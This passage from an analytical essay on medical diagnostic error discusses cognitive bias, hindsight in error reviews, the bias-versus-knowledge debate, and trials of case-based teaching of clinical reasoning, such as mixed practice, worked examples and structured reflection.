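The early findings would readily activate a script for heart failure. The weight loss should have raised some doubt, since people with worsening heart failure usually gain weight as they retain fluid. But the emergency resident ordered a diuretic and described the patient to the night resident as an "elderly woman with hypertension, diabetes, and heart failure". Nobody had confirmed that she had ever had heart failure. The emergency resident had presented a hypothesis as part of the patient's medical history, where it looked like an enabling condition, and had left out her arthritis.

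The night resident had six other admissions and could reach neither the emergency resident nor the son. In that night's problem list, the resident gave heart failure with no alternatives and treated the pro-BNP and the x-ray as confirmation. On the third day, two junior residents suspected a lung disease instead. Their senior doctor replied that heart failure is a clinical diagnosis, and the residents didn't raise the idea again. The junior residents had therefore activated a rival script, but the senior doctor, who made the decisions, had not.

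New information reopened the question on day 4. She had been taking infliximab for her arthritis. The drug suppresses the immune system and so makes infections such as tuberculosis more likely, and it was the enabling condition the doctors had been missing. The heart scan, ordered on the first day but lost in a queue, counted strongly against heart failure, and the nodules suggested a short list of lung diseases that included tuberculosis. The article gives no reason for the CT scan, so someone may already have had doubts.

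She went into respiratory failure during a procedure to examine her airways, and doctors then found a large pulmonary embolism. A day later, tests pointed to tuberculosis. She died two weeks after that, and the autopsy confirmed that tuberculosis had spread through her body.

### What hindsight adds

Mull and colleagues find seven biases in this case, including anchoring, framing and overconfidence. Anchoring reasonably describes how the senior doctor kept the diagnosis after the treatment failed to help. The evidence for availability bias is much weaker. Their example is that the emergency resident ordered the drug after a radiologist reported congestion, but that report was a good reason to suspect heart failure. Nothing shows that the diagnosis came to mind because of recent or frequent cases.

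The case also can't show what would have happened if one thing had been different. With an interpreter or the medication list on the first night, the same doctors might have thought of tuberculosis, whatever their biases. Or more sceptical doctors might have phoned the other health system and got the list sooner. Mull and colleagues use the story, which they call a "case scenario", to teach readers about bias, so they had reason to emphasise the details that illustrate it.

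Most importantly, a single case gives no information about patients with the same early findings who did have heart failure. Doctors who reasoned the same way about those patients would have been right, and nobody would have published the cases. Knowing the outcome also makes some details look more significant than they did at the time. In *Cognitive bias and diagnostic error (November 2015)* (2016), a letter responding to the article, a reader argues that doctors should question any diagnosis they haven't confirmed objectively within 24 hours. That may be good advice, but the reader listed the signs to check after learning that the woman did not have heart failure.

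Whether authors call an error "anchoring" seems to depend partly on how they tell the story. *Point-of-care ultrasound, anchoring bias, and acute pulmonary embolism* (Allen, Miller and colleagues, 2020) describes a 69-year-old man whom an urgent care clinic diagnosed with bronchitis. The next day he was worse, and emergency doctors found clots with a bedside ultrasound. The paper calls this anchoring, although it doesn't report that the clinic received any later evidence and ignored it. *Pulmonary Embolism in a Patient With Undifferentiated Dyspnoea* (Chor, 2025) describes a 76-year-old man who closely resembles the breathless man. His doctors first diagnosed worsening heart failure, then found a D-dimer about 70 times the upper limit of normal, and a CT scan showed clots in both lungs. Chor presents this as a difficult diagnosis and does not mention anchoring.

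A diagnosis can take a long time even when doctors consider many alternatives. *Delayed diagnosis of pulmonary angiosarcoma in a patient presenting with recurrent hemoptysis* (Javed, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with known heart failure whose doctors first treated him for pneumonia and worsening heart failure. They took 230 days to find his cancer, a type with fewer than 50 cases in the literature. In that time they tested him for fungal infections, tuberculosis and autoimmune disease. They also took samples from his lung and liver, which was the right kind of test, but the samples showed no cancer.

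### The same reasoning with two endings

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, measured how much the ending of a case affects the biases physicians see in it. They asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a doctor had worked on a case and mark which biases from a list were present. The physicians belonged to the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so they should have been better than most doctors at recognising bias. Each case had two plausible diagnoses. In half the cases the ending implied that the doctor had chosen the right one, and in the rest it implied the doctor had been wrong.

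The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They reported individual biases 73 to 125 percent more often when it seemed wrong. The reasoning described in each case was the same whichever ending they saw, so the difference is hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome changes how people judge the decisions that led to it. A reviewer who knew only that a diagnosis was wrong could fairly treat the error as evidence of poor reasoning, but these physicians could read about the reasoning itself.

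The reviewers also disagreed about which biases were present. Their agreement on individual biases, such as anchoring, was almost no better than chance, ranging from 0.000 to 0.044 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The experiment's results make it risky to count biases in known errors and treat the totals as a measure of what causes errors, but they don't show that biases are rare or that reviews are worthless. The researchers chose ambiguous cases that did not clearly illustrate any bias, and the physicians could neither interview the doctor involved nor discuss their answers. Reviewers might agree better about a clearer case, such as a doctor who ignored a normal heart scan. Counting biases is probably riskier when doctors review their own errors. In *Analysis of diagnostic error cases among Japanese residents*, residents chose their most memorable errors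 and identified the biases behind them after a short lecture on cognitive bias.

### Biased reasoning or missing knowledge?

Pat Croskerry, an emergency medicine specialist, and two co-authors argue in *The challenge of cognitive science for medical diagnosis* that the main cognitive source of error is poor judgement and reasoning rather than missing knowledge. They say analytic reasoning is less prone to error than fast, intuitive reasoning, and want medical schools to teach students about biases and how to counter them. Geoffrey Norman and five colleagues, including Mamede and Schmidt, argued in 2017 that both kinds of reasoning produce errors and that gaps in knowledge contribute significantly to them.

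Croskerry's side can cite reviews of real errors, including the one by Graber and colleagues, in which lack of knowledge rarely appears. Croskerry and colleagues add that almost 90 percent of American malpractice claims over diagnostic errors involved failures of decision-making or judgement. They also describe an analysis of 31 autopsy studies from intensive care, in which 28 percent of patients had a missed diagnosis. Doctors most often missed common diseases, which they presumably knew. Croskerry and colleagues think the doctors were concentrating on more complex diseases, but acknowledge that doctors also have more chances to miss common ones.

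The reflection experiments support this side too, because residents corrected some of their errors with knowledge they already had.

Norman and colleagues reply that if fast reasoning caused most errors, slowing down should prevent them. In several experiments, doctors told to be careful and systematic were no more accurate than those told to be quick. In another, residents could return to any case and change their diagnosis. About half their first diagnoses were wrong, but they changed only 8 percent of the wrong ones. Analysis can also lead to errors, because people can keep only a few things in mind at once and may lose track while weighing many findings.

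Norman and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Laura Zwaan and others that reviewed the hospital records of patients with and without errors. It found that some of the doctors' poor decisions were due to insufficient knowledge, and it found no evidence that biases had caused the errors. Including patients without errors makes this study more informative than a collection of known mistakes, though knowing how each case ended could still have influenced its reviewers. In a later study by the same group, cited by Mull and colleagues, doctors' failure to give enough consideration to a probable diagnosis contributed to an inaccurate diagnosis in breathless patients 23 percent of the time. That failure could come from either bias or poor knowledge.

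Croskerry's side can fairly answer the experiments on speed by pointing out that telling doctors to be careful doesn't tell them what to check. Structured reflection does, and it usually helps. But Norman and colleagues say this result supports their own view, because reflection works by making doctors retrieve and reorganise what they know about the competing diseases. In one experiment, reflection helped students with simple cases and residents with complex ones. This suggests that deliberate checking can catch errors, but only when the doctor knows enough about the diseases involved.

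The disagreement is partly about what counts as a lack of knowledge. In Feltovich and colleagues' study of heart defects, six participants never considered the correct disease but could describe it well afterwards. A reviewer who interviewed them would probably record that they knew the disease and attribute the error to premature closure. Norman and colleagues could say that the participants' knowledge was poorly organised, because the findings had not brought the disease to mind.

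A case in *Anchoring Bias With Critical Implications* (Etchells, 2015) is ambiguous in the same way. Doctors repeatedly attributed a man's pain in one foot to nerve damage, when the cause was a blocked artery, and he eventually lost the leg. Etchells attributes the error to anchoring and other biases, but points out that pain from this kind of nerve damage usually affects both feet, and that 15 percent of primary care patients with foot pain have poor blood flow. If the doctors did not know these facts, they lacked knowledge, but if they knew them and never applied them to this patient, the error could be evidence for either side.

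The same problem affects unusual cases. *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong* (Newman-Toker, 2013) cites a finding that doctors missed 4 percent of strokes with traditional symptoms and 64 percent of those with non-traditional ones. The doctors may have relied too heavily on the typical picture of a stroke, which is a bias, or their script for stroke may have allowed too little variation, which is a fault in their knowledge.

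The two sides also classify premature closure differently. Croskerry's side treats it as a failure to check a quick impression, whereas Norman and colleagues assign it mainly to analytic reasoning, because it happens while doctors are gathering and combining information. Graber's finding that premature closure is the most common cause of error can therefore support either view. Records can't show which kind of reasoning was at fault because, as Caddick and colleagues point out, nobody can tell from ordinary practice whether a doctor was thinking fast or slowly at a given moment.

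Experiments can separate the explanations better, because researchers can change what doctors know. Mamede and colleagues taught residents to compare similar diseases, and their results suggest that knowledge affects how easily a recent case misleads residents. Reviews of real errors could also be more informative if they included correctly diagnosed patients and hid the outcome from the reviewers for as long as possible. For example, before telling the breathless man's doctor about the clot, an interviewer could ask what would make one leg swell more than the other in a patient with heart failure. A doctor who immediately mentions a clot had the knowledge but did not use it, while one who can think only of heart failure needed to learn more about clots.

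## Trials of teaching with cases

Few breathless patients have a clot, so doctors who need to learn more about clots will learn slowly from patients alone. A teacher can present cases much faster, choose which ones students see together, and reveal what each patient had. In *How and When Should Clinical Reasoning Be Taught in Undergraduate Medicine*, Wark, Drovandi and colleagues (2025) found 50 studies of such teaching from 2014 to 2024.

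An exercise can help a student with the case at hand without helping with the next one, so a teaching trial has to test students on new cases. The test should preferably come after a delay, because students may do well straight after a lesson and then forget most of it. The trial also needs a comparison group that spends the same time on the same material in a different way, because students who spend two hours studying electrocardiograms will nearly always read them better than students who don't.

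### Mixing diseases during practice

Textbooks usually cover one disease at a time, with examples at the end of each chapter. A student who has just read about heart failure and then sees four patients with it never has to decide what is wrong with them. Hatala, Brooks and Norman (2003) point out in *Practice Makes Perfect* that on the ward the student has to work from the patient to the disease.

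First-year students at McMaster learned to diagnose ECGs in a two-hour session. Two groups of 33 had the same lesson and practised on the same 12 tracings. One group practised on each diagnosis straight after learning about it (blocked practice). The other learned about all the diagnoses first and then practised on the tracings in mixed order.

In *Evaluating the effect of instruction and practice schedule*, Monteiro, Melvin and colleagues (2017) repeated the comparison at the same university with a longer course and a delayed test.

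| | Hatala and colleagues | Monteiro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Students tested | 66 | 70 immediately, 51 later |
| Material | A few groups of diagnoses | 18 diagnoses, plus normal tracings |
| Practice | 12 tracings in all | Two or three tracings per diagnosis |
| Immediate test | Mixed 47%, blocked 30% | Within 1 percentage point |
| Test two to four weeks after the course | None | Mixed 24%, blocked 34% |

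The 17-point advantage in the first experiment amounts to one tracing out of six, though with 66 students it is unlikely to be due to chance. The order of practice may not explain the whole advantage. The researchers assigned whole sessions, rather than individual students, to each kind of practice. They encouraged the mixed group to compare competing diagnoses, which might have helped in any order. The mixed group also practised every diagnosis just before the test, whereas the blocked group had finished the first ones much earlier.

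Monteiro's students had a harder task. They averaged 27 percent on the final test, and one of the course's instructors scored only 85 percent. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that mixing helps only after students have some grasp of each disease. That is plausible, since someone who barely knows what a heart attack looks like on a tracing can't learn much by comparing it with something else. But the researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and 29 of the 80 students had dropped out by the final test.

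*What We Do and Do Not Know about Teaching Medical Image Interpretation* (Kok, van Geel and colleagues, 2017) reviews 81 papers. One of them, another comparison of mixed and blocked practice, found no difference. Mixed practice therefore has a good rationale, but its results in medicine have been inconsistent.

Monteiro and colleagues had a clearer result for spacing. Half the students took the course in three weekly sessions, and half took it in a single session of three and a half hours. The spaced group scored 52 percent on the immediate tests, and the single-session group scored 42 percent. On the final test, the scores were 34 and 24 percent. The immediate advantage appeared only in the second and third parts of the course, as expected, because both groups had covered the first part in the same way. However, some students in the single-session group waited longer for the final test.

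### Hundreds of quick examples

Philip Kellman, one of the psychologists who trained students to recognise skin lesions, also helped develop a program for heart tracings. Krasne, Stevens and colleagues (2020) tested it on medical students and emergency medicine residents in *Mastering Electrocardiogram Interpretation Skills Through a Perceptual and Adaptive Learning Module*. The program has 415 tracings of 15 types. It shows one at a time, gives the student 30 seconds to choose a diagnosis, and then marks the relevant features on the tracing. Types the student gets wrong or recognises slowly return sooner. The program drops a type once the student has identified three examples in a row within 15 seconds each.

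Third-year students needed 88 minutes on average to finish the program. In one group of 25, accuracy on new tracings rose from 45 to 80 percent, and the share they diagnosed correctly within 15 seconds rose from 26 to 63 percent. Much of the gain lasted. Fourth-year students who had used the program about 11 months earlier were 0.7 standard deviations more accurate than those who hadn't. Krasne and colleagues estimate that accuracy fell by about 13 percentage points a year.

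These are large effects for an hour and a half of work, but no comparison group spent that time studying tracings in another way. The results therefore can't show whether the program's rules for choosing tracings matter, or whether any well-marked set of 415 would work as well. Krasne and colleagues argue that extra time alone is an unlikely explanation, because people who had used the program matched or beat untrained people a year ahead of them. For students this comparison is weak evidence, because third-year and fourth-year students without the program scored about the same.

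The tests also closely resembled the training, as both used the same 15 answers and gave no information about the patient. The researchers left out abnormal heart rhythms and tried to choose tracings with one main abnormality. Kellman founded the company that develops the technology and holds patents on it.

Exemplar theory can explain the gains, because students stored hundreds of examples and then met similar ones. But the students also saw the important features marked after every answer, so they may have learned general descriptions as well.

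### Why a solved case can teach more than an unsolved one

Beginners often learn more from reading a solution than from solving the problem themselves. A worked example presents a patient, each step of the reasoning and the final diagnosis. Dyer, Hudon and colleagues (2015), in *Example-based learning*, attribute its advantage to the limits of working memory. A second-year student trying to diagnose the breathless man has to remember the findings while searching for diseases that might cause them and guessing what to ask next. This leaves little capacity for noticing that a clot usually affects one leg and heart failure both. In a worked example, someone else has done the searching, so the student can concentrate on how the findings fit together.

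The advantage of worked examples should shrink as students learn more, because they no longer have to search so hard. Students may also skim a solution and feel that they understand it. To counter this, teachers can leave the last few steps blank for students to fill in, or ask students to explain the solution to themselves. Dyer and colleagues tested self-explanation with 91 physiotherapy students who had all studied the same examples of choosing a treatment. Those who then wrote explanations scored 63 percent on new problems, compared with 53 percent for those who studied a finished diagram of the concepts and 51 percent for those who completed a diagram. The students who studied the finished diagram knew the concepts best, so learning the concepts and learning to apply them evidently benefited from different exercises.

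Examples can also include mistakes. In one about the breathless man, a fictional doctor might attribute the swollen left calf to heart failure. The program could then give only the correct answer or explain why heart failure is a poor explanation for one swollen calf. *Fostering diagnostic knowledge through computer-supported, case-based worked examples* (Kopp, Stark and Fischer, 2008) compared these two kinds of feedback, with and without errors in the examples, among 153 medical students learning about high blood pressure. The students learned most from examples with errors and full explanations. Errors followed only by the correct answer impaired learning.

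*Case-based learning with worked examples fosters medical students' diagnostic competence* (Kopp, 2009) reports the same pattern among 124 students who worked through six cases of an overactive thyroid and took the tests straight afterwards. This replication makes the result more convincing than most in the field. A likely reason for the pattern is that a student who doesn't understand why a step was wrong may remember the step and forget that it was a mistake.

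There is less evidence that the benefit lasts. In the first trial, 52 of the participants later did better on a regular exam than 145 students who had not taken part. But the participants may have been more motivated, and the other students had no program, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the errors. Heitzmann, in a doctoral thesis covering medicine, nursing and teaching, found that adding prompts to self-explain examples with errors helped in some conditions and did harm in others.

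### Building scripts one case at a time

Keemink, Custers and colleagues (2018), in *Illness script development in pre-clinical education through case-based clinical reasoning training*, examined a course for second-year students in Utrecht. In each of nine sessions, a small group worked through one patient from the first complaint to treatment. Two students led the discussion and a final-year student moderated.

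At least a month after the course exam, 32 students said everything they could about 15 diseases, five of which the course had covered. They then had 45 seconds to diagnose each of 12 new written cases, four of which involved diseases from the course. Each correct diagnosis earned two points, and each partly correct diagnosis earned one. The counts for the parts of the script are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

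| Average per disease or case | Covered in the course | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 14.5 | 12.1 |
| Statements about enabling conditions | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Statements about the fault | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Statements about consequences | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Diagnosis score, from 0 to 2 | 1.63 | 1.15 |

Keemink and colleagues treat the smaller share of statements about the biological fault as a sign of more mature scripts. But the share seems to be smaller simply because students knew more about the patients who get the covered diseases and how they present. They said as much about the biology of these diseases as about that of the others. The result is still encouraging for script theory, which holds that knowledge of patients' backgrounds usually comes late, because these students had gained some of it before they began training on the wards.

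The design leaves the cause of this advantage largely uncertain. The course had not covered the comparison diseases, and nobody tested the students beforehand. The covered diseases included migraine and diabetes, which many students know from friends or relatives. Giving the same tasks to students who had not taken the course would show whether the covered diseases were easier from the start. The students had also studied the covered diseases for an exam, so ordinary revision could have produced the same advantage.

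The results suggest that the benefit was limited to the diseases covered. Exam scores correlated at 0.57 with diagnosis of those diseases but only 0.09 with diagnosis of others. Keemink and colleagues doubt that any course would improve reasoning in general. Wark and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a trial of a computer game set in an emergency department. Playing it repeatedly improved students' reasoning about two kinds of case but not about the rest.

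How a course explains a disease may also matter. Kok and colleagues cite an experiment in which people learned more about x-rays from an explanation of what caused each feature than from a list of features. This fits the encapsulation theory, in which knowledge of biology connects the parts of a script.

### Reflecting on a case

*Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the method of structured reflection that Mamede's group developed. Applied to the breathless man, it would go as follows:

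1. Read the case and write down a first diagnosis, such as heart failure.
2. List the findings that support it, such as his medical history and swollen legs.
3. List the findings that speak against it, such as the sudden onset and the larger left calf.
4. List what the diagnosis predicts but the patient lacks, such as several days of worsening.
5. Name other possible diagnoses, such as an embolism, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for each.
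6. Choose the diagnosis that fits best.

Reflection as a teaching method is supposed to improve the student's illness scripts as well as the current diagnosis, because comparing two diseases finding by finding shows where they differ.

Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of practising on cases in *Reflection as a strategy to foster medical students' acquisition of diagnostic competence*. The 46 fourth-year students practised by reflecting, by giving an immediate diagnosis or by listing several possible diagnoses. Between an immediate test and a later one, scores rose in the reflection group and fell in the other two. Scores don't usually rise without further teaching. Perhaps reflection showed the students what they didn't know, and some of them looked it up.

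In a second trial, reported in *How can students' diagnostic competence benefit most from practice with clinical cases* (Mamede, van Gog and colleagues, 2014), reflection also helped students diagnose related diseases they had not practised. If they had learned only to match new patients to the practice cases, we would expect little benefit with those diseases. But they may have considered these diseases as alternatives while reflecting, so the result isn't evidence of a general skill.

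Ibiapina, Mamede and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of free, cued and modelled reflection on medical students' diagnostic competence*, compared three forms of reflection among 115 fifth-year and sixth-year students. Those who studied a correct, completed reflection learned more, with less effort, than those who reflected without guidance. Prompts also helped. A completed reflection is a kind of worked example, so this result supports the argument about working memory. It also shows that the benefit doesn't come only from working harder.

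The evidence that reflection improves the diagnosis at hand is more mixed among students. Wark and colleagues report that in *Effects of deliberate reflection on diagnostic accuracy, confidence and diagnostic calibration* (Costa Filho, Moura and colleagues, 2019), sixth-year students diagnosed 50 percent of skin cases correctly with reflection and 38 percent without it. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* (Lambe, Hevey and Kelly, 2018) had 186 participants, compared with 61 in the Costa Filho study. Neither a short nor a long version of the procedure made them more accurate than relying on first impressions did. As in the experiments on distracting features, the benefit may depend on how well participants already know the diseases.

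Some trials combine reflection with other help. In *Effects of reflection and immediate feedback to improve clinical reasoning* (Choi, Oh and colleagues, 2020), students on a dermatology placement who reflected and received immediate feedback became more accurate than students who had extra lectures or the usual placement. The feedback alone might have caused the improvement.

### Warnings and checklists

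In structured reflection, doctors consider the diseases a patient might have. General training against bias covers errors such as anchoring, and teachers then warn doctors to slow down or give them a checklist to use with any patient. Such general training is attractive because teachers would need only one course for all diseases.

Wark and colleagues include one favourable trial, from 2016, in which Keng Sheng Chew and others gave final-year students in Malaysia a tutorial on cognitive biases and a checklist. These students scored higher on clinical decision-making than a control group. Otherwise there is little evidence that general training works. Keemink and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which Schmidt and Mamede judged that teaching the process of reasoning is largely ineffective, while teaching that builds knowledge has limited support. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in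 Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results, including an experiment in which deliberate thought made residents more accurate on complex cases but made students less accurate.

One reason may be that a general warning applies equally to correct diagnoses. Suppose that 80 of 100 first diagnoses are right. If a warning leads doctors to correct 20 percent of the wrong ones but also to abandon 5 percent of the right ones, they gain four correct diagnoses and lose four, so they are no more accurate despite spending more time on every patient.

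The breathless man's doctor could also know about anchoring and still not know that a recent operation raises the risk of a clot. A checklist that asked about recent surgery and uneven calves would be more useful, because it would supply knowledge about clots. The "immunising" training might have worked the same way, since it taught residents to compare particular diseases.

### Forty-six successes out of fifty

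Wark and colleagues report that 46 of their 50 studies found an improvement. This is weaker evidence that the teaching works than it seems, because many of the studies had no comparison group and journals may be more willing to publish successes. The 46 also include a study that described how expert teachers work on ward rounds but didn't measure whether students improved.

The review also pools six controlled trials and finds an average gain of 2.23 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.67 to 3.80. But the trials used different tests, and a point on one isn't equivalent to a point on another, so the average has no clear meaning. The results also varied much more than chance would explain. Two of the six were "pseudo-randomised", according to their titles.

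The six trials that Wark and colleagues pooled can't show that teaching fails in years 1 and 2. Their table lists third-year or fourth-year students in five of the trials and gives no year for the sixth. They nevertheless report no significant benefit for "pre-clinical" students, whom they define as those in years 1 and 2, and conclude that teaching works better in the clinical years. Keemink's results with second-year students suggest that early teaching may succeed.

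The review is more persuasive about the gaps in the research. Most studies tested a single short exercise, and hardly any followed students for long. Kok and colleagues found a related problem in research on teaching with medical images, where two thirds of the papers evaluated whole courses or computer modules. When a new course differs from the old one in many ways, teachers can't tell from a better result which changes to copy.

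### Which cases to choose

The successful programs used very different numbers of cases. Keemink's students spent a whole session on one patient, while Krasne's saw hundreds of tracings. Learning to read tracings may take many more examples than learning the outline of a disease, because it depends on recognising shapes that vary from patient to patient. None of these trials varied the number of cases while keeping total study time the same, so they don't show how many are enough.

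Varied practice cases probably help too, because students have to recognise diseases in patients they haven't seen. Exemplar theory implies that the cases should cover the ways a disease can look in different people. Cases of lung clots, for example, would include patients who already have heart failure. But the trials didn't compare varied sets of cases with uniform sets of the same size.

The best order for typical and unusual cases is also uncertain. Hatala and colleagues describe an experiment in which students taught one another a new category. They started with typical examples, contrasted these with examples from outside the category, and ended with borderline ones. Monteiro's explanation suggests a similar order, with mixed practice only after students know the basic pictures. Teaching only typical cases may be a mistake. Wark and colleagues describe a study in which final-year students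 on a simulation day kept looking for a definite answer and became discouraged when they couldn't find one. The study's researchers suspected that simulations had taught the students to expect textbook patients.

Practice cases can also distort students' sense of how common a disease is, as working in a specialty can distort a doctor's. Kok and colleagues cite a study in which the proportion of normal images in the practice set affected the balance between missed abnormalities and false alarms.

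### From practice cases to patients

None of these trials showed that doctors went on to diagnose real patients more accurately. The closest result in *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* comes from hospital doctors who used a guided reflection tool to review patients who had returned to hospital. They changed how they planned discharges, and fewer patients came back within 30 days. But planning a discharge is a different task from recognising a disease, and the doctors reviewed their own patients rather than practice cases.

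A trial with real patients would have to be large. Emergency doctors found about one in five of the embolisms in the veterans with heart failure. If training raised that to three in ten, researchers would need about 290 embolisms in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. At 1.1 embolisms per 100 visits, each group would need roughly 27,000 visits, and more if some doctors are much better than others. That is too many for a single medical school, but a hospital system the size of the veterans' could run the trial by training a random half of its emergency doctors and following the records of both groups' patients.
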